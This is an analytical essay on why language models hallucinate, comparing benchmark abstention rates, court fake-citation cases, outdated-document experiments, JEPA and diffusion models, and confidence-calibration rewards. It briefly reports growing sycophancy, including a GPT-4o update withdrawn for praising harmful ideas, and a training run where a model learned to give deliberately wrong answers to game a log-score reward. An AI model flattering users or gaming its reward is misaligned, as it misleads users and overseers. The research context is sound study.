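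Gemini 3.1 Pro answered slightly fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but made 15 fewer mistakes per 100 questions, because it gave wrong answers to only half of the questions it didn't get right. The difference is almost entirely in how often the models abstained. Companies seem to have had different priorities from the start. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, mainly to accuracy. The best models then scored just above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

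The highest accuracy on the test has risen from 39% in November 2025. An earlier 2026 page from Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.5 first with 57%, and Fable 5.1 reached 68% in the autumn. Kalai and Vempala's theorem implies that errors should fall as knowledge grows, but this is only a weak test of the two diagnoses, because neither LeCun nor Bengio denies that a bigger model with more data will remember more facts.

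Abstention is more revealing, because a model can use it well only if something inside the network separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Gemini 4 Carbon gives no definite answer to about 37 of every 100 questions, and 93% of the answers it does give are correct. If it skipped questions at random, it would have to be able to answer 93% of all the questions correctly to reach that figure, but the most accurate model on the same page answers 68% correctly. Carbon therefore has usable uncertainty about short factual questions, which favours Bengio on one of the points where the two accounts differed.

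This is also awkward for Bengio because none of these models is a Scientist AI, yet at least one developer has produced fairly selective abstention. But an abstention conveys much less information than a posterior probability. A user who gets an answer from Carbon can infer from the benchmark that such answers are usually right, though not whether this one deserves 60% or 99% confidence.

Developers can also strike a poor balance between answering and abstaining. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Since the net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers must have been right. Mythos 5.1 is therefore better on accuracy alone, but worse for people who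 want to avoid wrong answers, and the change is little evidence of what either model knows. This isn't a general trend at Anthropic, which describes hallucination as markedly improved between two of its smaller models, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

Hallucination rates varied widely among the models of mid-2026. Shrimpton lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Architecture is a poor explanation for this variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both generate text autoregressively, yet when they fail to answer a question correctly, DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than three times as likely to give a wrong answer rather than decline. LeCun could reply that GLM-5.2 may know no more about the world than DeepSeek's model and may only have learned to decline. That is a fair description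 of what abstention training does, but it would still help a user who needs to avoid false statements, and LeCun's claim was that such models cannot be made factual.

Shrimpton blames the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-5.2, and thinks very large models never learn to admit ignorance. But Fable 5, which Shrimpton calls one of the biggest models in the world, has about half of DeepSeek's hallucination rate in the same post. Shrimpton's other evidence is one programming request that was impossible to meet as written. GLM-5.2 recognised the problem after about 800 tokens, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used 7,700 and confidently produced incorrect code. A single prompt can't establish anything about the effect of size, but this one shows that a model can reason at length and still give a false answer.

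Very low hallucination rates need the same caution as very high ones, because a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. On an earlier Artificial Analysis page, the lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

The leading models of November 2026 still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Both rates are well below GPT-5.5's 86%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra on the test. If Astra gets about two-thirds of the questions right, as Fable 5.1 did, it answers about 20 in 100 incorrectly, compared with 37 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's improvement in this generation probably comes from both higher accuracy and more frequent abstention, though it remains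 far behind Google on abstention.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that abstaining more often could still prevent many errors. On 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions that people at the company wrote, Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9% without web search, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of the model's system card. That leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right, so Mythos Preview was much more knowledgeable, but it still guessed on about two-thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

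Better reasoning doesn't seem to close the gap in knowledge. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. The two halves may differ in difficulty, but these results are what one would expect if thinking longer helps a model draw conclusions from facts it knows and does little to supply facts it never learned.

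### False claims in everyday conversations

Few people ask chatbots long lists of hard trivia questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card describes a test that instead uses prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model, with web access, looks for factual errors in the answers. The card reports both the share of all claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one major error.

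| Model | Claims that are wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The middle row shows that GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, the model it replaced, on both measures. Aigazine, which published these figures, says GPT-5.2 reduced hallucinations by 30 to 40%. Answers with a major error fell by 34% compared with GPT-5.1 but by 21% compared with GPT-5, so part of the improvement only reversed the increase in errors from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Three models are too few to show a trend, but these results show that a company's newer model isn't always more accurate than its previous one.

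The two columns also bear on error compounding. If each answer contained 20 claims, and each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 15% of GPT-5.2's answers would contain an error, but the table shows 5.8%. The difference may arise because most errors are minor, because answers contain fewer than 20 claims, or because errors cluster in a few bad answers, as Chakrabarti found in smaller models. Testing LeCun's formula on these conversations would require knowing how the error rate changes with answer length, which an average over all lengths doesn't show.

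These rates depend heavily on which model and which prompts OpenAI used. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a press report, *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), gave its rate of incorrect claims as 9.6%, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. That is nearly nine times the 1.1% in the table above, which is for the version that reasons first. Reading the two GPT-5 figures as a sequence would wrongly suggest a large improvement. The comparison with GPT-4o is sounder, with the rate of incorrect claims down by 26% and the share of answers containing a major error down by 44%. The press report also concluded that roughly one in ten of GPT-5's responses might contain a hallucination, but the 9.6% is a share of claims, and a response with several claims is more likely to contain an error than a single claim is to be wrong.

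OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) changes the denominator again by measuring hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. Rates from these cases should be higher than in ordinary use, because users have already caught a model making a mistake in them. They also leave out falsehoods that nobody notices, which would usually include a wrong birthday for a little-known scientist.

### Invented references in tests and in court

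A Stanford study from November 2026 suggests that language models have nearly stopped inventing references. Gubailovsky (2026) reports on it in the Russian magazine TechInsider, in an article whose title translates as *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*. For the study, Owen Queen and a colleague chose 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the prompts from those papers to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026.

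Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in newer models, on average about 16 months after the first paper described them. Two years after publication, about 60% were still noticeable. The habit of reasoning too long about simple sums lasted a month and a half, while stereotyped descriptions of Black women lasted more than three years. The newest models hardly ever cited works that don't exist.

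The Stanford result is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's conclusion that it is not statistically inevitable for models to invent references. It is also evidence against the idea that only a different architecture could fix the problem.

LeCun has a good answer, though, because all 50 quirks were well known and the researchers used the original prompts. Developers had good reason to train on cases like these, and he expects post-training to repair such cases. Models now nearly always count the letters in "strawberry" correctly, which was once a famous failure, but they may not have become good at spelling in general. A fairer test would probe the same weakness with prompts in a form no developer had seen. The near absence of invented references also doesn't show whether models have learned more real ones or have learned not to offer any when unsure.

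Three of the 50 quirks became stronger, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which produces false statements when they are mistaken. Gubailovsky recalls that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it praised even harmful ideas, and that the company blamed training that relied too heavily on users' momentary approval. The update did not change the architecture, so Bengio's diagnosis fits better, although the fault here came from rewarding what people like to hear, and imitation of human text was at most a starting point.

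Court records seem to contradict the Stanford result. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-generated fake citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

These counts don't give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in the same period. The tracker's total is also cumulative, so it can only rise. About 1,400 of the cases entered the record in one year, some seven times as many as in all the time before. The same increase would have occurred if lawyers had used AI for fourteen times as many filings and the risk per filing had halved. Better detection would also raise the count, since an invented precedent enters the record only when someone looks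 for it and fails to find it. The lawyers may also have used free or older models, while the Stanford finding concerns the newest.

So the court figures are poor evidence about whether models have improved, but better evidence of harm. A lawyer who finds that the citations are usually real may check them less carefully, so the final document can contain as many false citations as before even if the model produces fewer. Consultants have had the same problem. In October 2025 the Australian branch of Deloitte refunded part of the AU$440,000 or so it had charged for a government review, after readers found made-up academic references and an invented quotation in it.

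### What looking things up can and cannot repair

A search engine can supply facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. If a reliable page gives Kalai's birthday, a model that finds the page no longer has to choose between guessing and abstaining. It must instead find the right document, report it faithfully and notice when the document is wrong, a task closer to Vectara's than to SimpleQA's.

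*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on facts that had changed, such as medical advice that later evidence had overturned. When given no document, all the models were nearly perfect on long-settled changes. On recent changes, accuracy dropped to 61% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The drop was statistically significant for ten of the twelve models, though the recent questions may also have been somewhat harder.

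The researchers then supplied a single outdated document, which overturned correct answers in every model and every field. The effect was largest in medicine, where, under one set of instructions, Llama-70B lost 91% of its correct answers and Qwen-72B lost 85%. Rates for software questions were lower, between 17% and 35%. Larger models were not consistently less susceptible. GPT-5.5 could answer between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly without a document, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

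Suppose a model is right 95% of the time without searching, 99% of the time when it finds a current document, and keeps only 11% of its correct answers when it finds an outdated one, as GPT-5.5 did in medicine. If a share *r* of the documents is outdated, searching makes the model more accurate only when

0.99(1 − *r*) + 0.95 × 0.11 × *r* > 0.95

which holds when *r* is below about 4.5%, or one document in 22. For an obscure birthday the calculation comes out quite differently, because a model that is right 0.3% of the time without help has almost nothing to lose by searching. The benefit of web search is therefore greatest for the isolated facts that models never learned and smallest, or negative, where they already know the answer and the web is full of old versions.

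Some of these reversals may not be errors, because people who supply a document usually want the answer to come from it. An answer that repeated the outdated advice would get full marks on a test of faithfulness to the document. It would contain no intrinsic error, meaning that it wouldn't contradict the document, but it would still be factually wrong.

Bengio's distinction between assertions and facts describes the failure well. An old guideline is good evidence that a medical body once recommended a treatment, but weak evidence that the treatment is right today. GPT-5.5 had the correct answer before it saw the document, but then seems to have treated the old recommendation as established fact. LeCun would say that the model failed because it has no lasting representation of the world to check what it reads against. The results are consistent with both explanations, although the high scores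 without a document show that the network held the right information in some form.

Voss describes a comparison of AI platforms that the marketing firm First Page Sage published in October 2026. As in the benchmark results, platforms that declined to answer more often also hallucinated less. But on the three lowest-ranked platforms, the citations were wrong more often than the answers were, so the presence of a source was not a reliable sign of accuracy there.

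Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to assess the answers people get from chatbots. Its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they scored the answers to 22 of these questions by hand for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

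Asking a chatbot the same question every day catches errors that a single test would miss. If the chatbot answers correctly with probability 80%, someone who asks once will probably conclude that it knows the answer, while someone who asks on 70 days should expect about 14 wrong answers. A model that samples from its uncertainty and states each result as fact would be expected to vary in this way, but changes in the product or in the pages it finds could also cause the variation.

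Full Fact found that the chatbots were accurate and reliable on many of the questions, and that none repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. But several presented outdated information as current or did not account for a change in a policy or figure, much as in the experiment with old documents. They also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A test with one-line answers would often miss this last error, because the rule is real and the answer is wrong only in omitting where it applies.

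## Trials of the architectural remedy

The hallucination rates above come from autoregressive models, so they can't show whether another architecture would hallucinate less. Researchers have tested LeCun's alternative mainly on video and robots. The best evidence on whether writing from left to right causes hallucination comes from diffusion language models, which revise a whole block of text at once.

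### From encodings to an answer

LeCun calls his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an observation such as a video frame into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor, uses that list to estimate the encoder's list for the next observation, rather than the observation itself. LeCun wants the encoder to drop whatever is unpredictable and keep the rest. In LeCun and Manyika, he compares this with the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and ignores the positions of individual molecules.

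Let *s*(*x*) be the encoding of the present observation, *a* an action, and *s*(*y*) the encoding of something that might come next. A simple energy function is the squared distance between the predicted encoding and the candidate's:

*F*(*x*, *a*, *y*) = ‖Pred(*s*(*x*), *a*) − *s*(*y*)‖²

Training lowers this energy for pairs that really follow each other, but it can do so trivially if the encoder gives every frame the same numbers. In this failure, which researchers call collapse, the predictor is always right and the energy is zero everywhere, but the system has learned nothing.

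To keep a model from giving every input the same encoding, contrastive methods create corrupted examples and train the model to assign them higher energy. Other methods force the encodings to differ from one another. According to PPC Land, LeCun's 2025 slides use VICReg, which rewards encodings for carrying a lot of information. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) instead requires the encodings to follow a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction.

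Once trained, the system can plan. Suppose someone asks how to clear a cup off a table quickly without breaking it, and the encoding has two numbers, the share of the table that is clear and the time used. The ideal result is then (1, 0).

| Candidate answer | Predicted result | Energy | Cup intact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push it off the edge | (1, 0.1) | 0.01 | No |
| Carry it to the sink | (1, 0.4) | 0.16 | Yes |
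| Leave it for someone else | (0, 1) | 2 | Yes |

Pushing the cup has the lowest energy but violates the constraint, so the system selects carrying it and only then puts the answer into words. According to The Decoder, LeCun would build such constraints into the system as guardrails that rule out certain actions.

With three candidates, the system can score them all. Most interesting problems have far too many, as LeCun points out with the example of finding the shortest route through many cities. He would search a continuous space of representations, where a program can improve a candidate in small steps, rather than search token sequences.

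### What these systems have done so far

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the 2026 survey *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey*. It correctly identified the motion in a clip 77.3% of the time on one standard test. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should grasp and move objects in places it had not seen, if people supplied intermediate goals. V-JEPA 2 can also help answer questions about a video, but for that the researchers used its encoder to train a large language model, so a language model still writes the answers.

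*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) describes a driving system that plans by search. The system predicts where each of 256 possible paths would lead and picks the one whose result is closest to a goal. It came within 4.0 metres of goals that were 20 metres away on average. With 32 times as many candidate paths (8,192), the distance fell to 2.8 metres, a reduction of less than a third. Scoring 256 paths took 0.8 seconds. If the time grows in proportion, scoring 8,192 would take about 26 seconds, which is too long for a moving car.

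The goal in this test was a real observation from later in the drive. That is a fair way to isolate the quality of a world model, but a factual question comes with no such goal. If a system asked for someone's birthday already had the encoding of the right date, it would not need to search for it.

Balestriero's LeWAM, from October 2026, raised the success rate on tasks involving physical contact from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7%, and on long tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%. It still failed more than half of the long tasks. This fits Sawtell-Rickson's point that a world model's errors can accumulate too, though long tasks may be harder for other reasons.

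In a smaller experiment, *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) trained a JEPA on the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The model predicted the next five steps better than strong baselines, but its planning was less reliable over longer distances. It could move Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. When the goal was further away, it could not reliably get him to jump over the first major obstacle. This was one person's replication of a small model, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

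Dina reports that AMI Labs raised a seed round of about $1 billion, which gives it plenty of money to improve on these results. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints LeCun's circle released in late May support the theory behind JEPA but show that current models are brittle.

The results described here all measure how well a system recognises motion, controls a robot, drives or plays a game, not how often it makes false statements about facts. They support LeCun's claim that JEPAs can learn something useful about the physical world, but they don't test his claim that this would make answers factual.

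### Language models that do not write from left to right

A diffusion language model begins with a block of random or blank tokens and improves the whole block over several passes. In each pass, the prediction at every position can depend on all the others, including later ones. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining its autoregressive model Gemma 4, works on 256 tokens at a time and takes about 12 passes on average. It can change tokens it chose in earlier passes. Once a block is finished, its text is fixed, so long answers are still autoregressive from one block to the next. A birthday or a short biography fits in a single block, so LeCun's assumption that a model can't take back a token does not hold for such answers.

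LeCun regards diffusion as a relative of his own approach. He told Manyika that a diffusion network learns which way to move from corrupted data toward real data, and that following the slope of an energy function could do the same. But diffusion language models learn from text and predict tokens, without a world model trained on video. Experiments with them test whether the order in which a model generates tokens causes hallucination, which is only one part of his diagnosis.

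*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared base models of similar size on 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia. LLaDA-8B has much the same architecture as LLaMA-3-8B but was trained on different text. Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are a more closely matched pair because Dream's developers started from Qwen's trained network.

| Per 100 questions | Writing order | Right | Declined | Wrong | Share of attempted answers that are wrong |
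|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 10 | 29 | 61 | 86% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 4 | 21 | 75 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 9 | 18 | 73 | 89% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 6 | 27 | 67 | 93% |

Both diffusion models answered fewer questions correctly and were wrong more often when they gave an answer. Dream still gave fewer wrong answers in total than Qwen, because it declined more questions. Its refusals may not reflect caution, since a later version of Dream often refused or returned nothing.

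If writing from left to right were the main cause of drift, diffusion models should have their biggest advantage in long answers. Guo and Tan asked for texts of up to 1,024 tokens and checked each claim against Wikipedia. It supported fewer of the diffusion models' claims, with 27.1% for LLaDA compared with 40.8% for LLaMA, and 34.5% for Dream compared with 37.6% for Qwen. The diffusion models also did worse when asked about invented species and medicines. Dream described 98.5% of them as real, compared with 94% for Qwen.

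Guo and Tan say the problem arises partly because these two models, unlike DiffusionGemma, can't revise a token once they have chosen it. An early mistake stays in place, and the model has to fit the rest of the text around it. Sometimes a stray number or programming term appears near the end of the block, and the model then writes a passage that leads up to it, turning a biography into a mathematics lesson. Snowballing can therefore distort the text before a wrong token as well as the text after it.

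One result favours LeCun. Dream's long answers improved steadily as the number of passes rose from 128 to 1,024, so using more computation to refine an answer did help. LLaDA, which in practice fills in its text mostly from left to right, did not improve. The comparison may also be unfair to diffusion models, because neither Dream nor LLaDA had trained on blocks as long as 1,024 tokens.

Results for post-trained models are mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini accepted 39% of the invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the autoregressive model it was built from. On the Wikipedia questions, however, the two models got 90% and 91% of their attempted answers wrong. About 70% of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals used one of two stock phrases, which suggests that post-training gave it a tendency to refuse. Dream's post-trained version achieved 95% precision in long answers by making only 23 claims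 across the whole test, while Qwen's made 13,281.

DiffusionGemma allows a cleaner comparison because the same trained network can generate text either way. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both modes and for the original Gemma 4, all with reasoning switched on.

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
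| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| MMMLU (many languages) | 86.3 | 82.2 | 81.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |

On the two broad knowledge tests, most of the loss remains when the retrained network writes from left to right, so the retraining must have caused that part. The writing order accounts for only about one point. On GPQA Diamond, which demands more reasoning, diffusion accounts for 6.6 of the 9.1 points lost. Google DeepMind partly attributes the loss to a short training run and reinforcement learning that aimed at speed, so a model trained for diffusion from the start might do better. For now, Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, recommends the standard Gemma 4 where quality matters most. None of the benchmarks in the technical report measures hallucination.

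The report also gives an example in which diffusion clearly helps. DeepMind's researchers asked both models for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then had to correct its answer to −25. DiffusionGemma's leading answer was also −1 at first, but it changed to −15 and then to −25 as the reasoning took shape later in the block. Gemma 4's error is the same failure that Zhang and colleagues found when ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered "yes" or "no" too soon, and here LeCun's complaint about writing order is right. But this answer can be worked out from the question, unlike a person's birthday.

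*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) reports 96.7% accuracy for Gemma 4 and 93% to 96% for DiffusionGemma on about 30 short factual questions. One answer shifts accuracy by about three percentage points, so the test can't distinguish between the two models. The paper also reports that DiffusionGemma tends to settle earlier words first, though much less strictly than an autoregressive model does.

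Writing order might matter more when a model has to describe an image, but the results of one test are mixed. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the share of objects mentioned in models' captions that are not in the picture. The diffusion model Dream-VL had the lowest share of all the models tested, 11.7%, compared with 14.0% for the autoregressive Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For Dimple, another diffusion model, the share was 19.6% when it wrote by diffusion and 16.2% when it wrote in an autoregressive style.

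Most of these models are small. Ermon's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* calls Mercury 2.5 the largest diffusion language model ever trained and compares it with low-cost models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, but gives no hallucination rate. On the evidence so far, dropping the left-to-right order has not made language models more truthful about facts. Large models trained for diffusion from the start might still be more truthful.

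### When a falsehood has low energy

The main objection to LeCun's remedy is that it would give low energy to answers near the training data and higher energy to others, whether or not they are true. If many pages repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, that answer would get a low energy. The system would then have learned, by a different training method, the same misconception that Lin and colleagues found in GPT-3.

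A birthday that never appears in the data causes a different problem. "Kalai was born on 15 June" resembles thousands of true sentences about other people, so it may well get a low energy, and the system has no basis for giving the true date a lower one. Contrastive training could raise the energy of wrong dates by taking a true sentence and changing the date in it, but only if the data contained the true sentence. Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't apply directly to a JEPA, because a JEPA doesn't fit a probability distribution over texts. But a JEPA trained on the same text would lack the same information.

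The design might even make rare facts harder to keep. An encoder of the kind LeCun wants discards details that the predictor can't predict. Nobody could work out a computer scientist's birthday from the rest of a page about his research, so the encoder might treat the date as noise. Rules against collapse would counter this tendency, since they reward encodings that carry more information. A famous person's birthday is also safer, because it appears with the name on many pages, which makes it predictable. The obscure facts that language models already get wrong would then be most at risk. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by training a JEPA on text with a known set of rare facts and probing the encodings to see which facts remain.

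Declining to answer when even the lowest energy is too high would be a reasonable defence, but only if wrong answers usually have higher energies than right ones.

Asaria and colleagues measured how uncertain DiffusionGemma was about each token when it first settled on it. This measure differs from an energy but could serve the same purpose. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer to school mathematics problems, the model had been more confident in the right answer 75% of the time. On factual questions the figure was 47%, no better than chance. The factual test produced only nine wrong answers, so this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if an arithmetic error conflicts with the rest of the calculation while a wrong date has nothing to conflict with.

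### What video and action can add

LeCun replies that his systems would learn from different data. In his 2025 slides, he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text used to train a large language model. He argues that children learn within months, from what they see, that objects fall and continue to exist when out of sight.

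Such evidence can expose some falsehoods. According to PPC Land, the prediction error of V-JEPA models rises sharply when objects in a video break the laws of physics. A system with this ability might reject unworkable instructions for moving a sofa, however often people had repeated them online. Acting can provide further evidence, because an experiment can distinguish between explanations that fit passive observations equally well. LeCun gives the example of eight-month-old babies who repeatedly throw toys off a highchair to check that they fall. He wants future systems to experiment in a similar way when their predictions are uncertain.

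Names, dates and citations are different. A four-year-old who has taken in 10¹⁴ bytes knows very few birthdays, and learned those by being told. Neither a wrong date nor a reference that combines a real author with a nonexistent title violates the laws of physics. Videos do contain some facts of this kind, for example when someone reads out a date or films a gravestone. But that evidence is still language, which can be wrong or missing just as it can on a web page, and the encoder would have to preserve a small detail, which its training does little to encourage.

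LeCun seems to accept much of this. The Decoder reports that in his debate with Adam Brown, he granted that language models have superhuman knowledge in text form. In *The Annotated JEPA*, Litman (2026) summarises LeCun's view that predicting the next token means modelling how people communicate, not physical reality, which is close to Bengio's diagnosis. Litman adds that JEPA is meant to avoid wasting capacity on irrelevant pixels, a problem that does not arise in the same way with words.

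A system can check a citation by looking it up. Language models with web search already do this, though outdated documents can mislead them. LeCun's planner could improve on them by searching only when its own answer is likely to be wrong, but it would need a good estimate of that likelihood.

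## Trials of the calibrated-belief remedy

Any system that chooses between answering, searching and abstaining needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong. Developers can train existing language models to produce this estimate by changing only the reward in post-training, which is a modest version of Bengio's remedy. Bengio's own proposal also changes the training data and what the network learns to predict, and it is much further from a working system.

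### Paying a model for honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, which rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) treats this as a key limitation of the method.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after each answer. They then used the reward

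reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts that dates from 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by stating the true probability.

One line of algebra shows why. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

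*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, and any other confidence lowers the average score. A model that reports *q* = *p* averages *p*², so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model averages 0.36 by reporting 60% confidence and 0.20 by claiming certainty. Claiming certainty about an unknown birthday loses about 0.99 on average, while giving a date with 0.3% confidence scores close to zero.

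This reward is related to the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed, under which a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Multiplying their scores by 1 − *t* gives 1 − *t* points for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one. If a system answers whenever *q* is above *t*, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is *q* − *q*²/2 for a right answer and −*q*²/2 for a wrong one. These are half the rewards in the formula above, so training with the Brier score prepares a model for all thresholds at once.

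Other penalties that look reasonable can fail. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and *c*, without the square, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a recent method, which uses an absolute difference but with a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not proper. The paper also works out which rewards favour both accuracy and honest confidence when a model gives a single answer.

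The logarithmic score is proper, but adding it to a reward for correctness can favor deliberate errors. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports that confidence would lose 0.19 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. The deliberate error scores higher whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this on a game of predicting the next of several random draws. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. With the Brier score, it kept trying and got 34.4% right. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not resort to deliberate errors.

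*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) also uses a logarithmic score, but applies it to the model's confidence in an answer it has already given. The model therefore can't raise its score by changing its answers, as long as the training affects only its confidence. Accuracy fell to zero when Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone and let the training affect the whole output, but held at 62% when they restricted the training to the part of the output about confidence.

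### What the new reward changed

The main experiment used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. To create real uncertainty, the researchers removed one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the training questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

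| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Six other tests: right | Calibration error | SimpleQA alone: right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points | 13.5% | 81 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points | 12.4% | 88 points |
| Reward for correctness and honest confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points | 12.1% | 34 points |

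The model became well calibrated on the kind of question it had trained on, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment on mathematics, calibration error fell from 26 points to 10 and accuracy was almost unchanged.

SimpleQA tests recall of isolated facts, so its results matter most for hallucination. The new reward did not reduce the number of false answers. About 88% of the model's answers were still wrong, and its average confidence could have been as high as 46%. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model was more confident in the right one only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

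One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained for correctness alone answered Laurence C. Smith, with 100% confidence. The model trained with the new reward answered David W. Schiedek, with 25% confidence, noting that he was not a well-known oceanographer. A user would have good reason to doubt the second answer, but the model still invented it. In its analysis of its uncertainty, the model also hallucinated that the society's website did not give the winner, although it had not consulted the website.

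The model was also underconfident at times. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it got 91% of the questions right but had a calibration error of 30 points, which is possible only if its stated confidence was often too low. The model trained for correctness alone had a calibration error of 9 points on the same test, because it gave near-certain confidence for every answer and was right most of the time.

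Changing the prompt reduced error much less than changing the reward. When the researchers told the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points even without this analysis, and its answers were less than half as long as usual. The method also worked on two other models, though less well on Qwen3-8B, whose error fell from 36 points to 23.

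On unfamiliar tests, the trained model's confidences in incompatible answers also often added up to more than 100%. Filbry and colleagues found the same kind of incoherence across separate conversations.

Later work has kept the basic method. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and uses both confidence estimates in training. That could help with long calculations, where a doubtful step is easier to spot than a doubtful result. It may not help when a model invents the name of an award winner, because the model may not have used any reasoning to produce the name.

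### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when *p* is above 50%.

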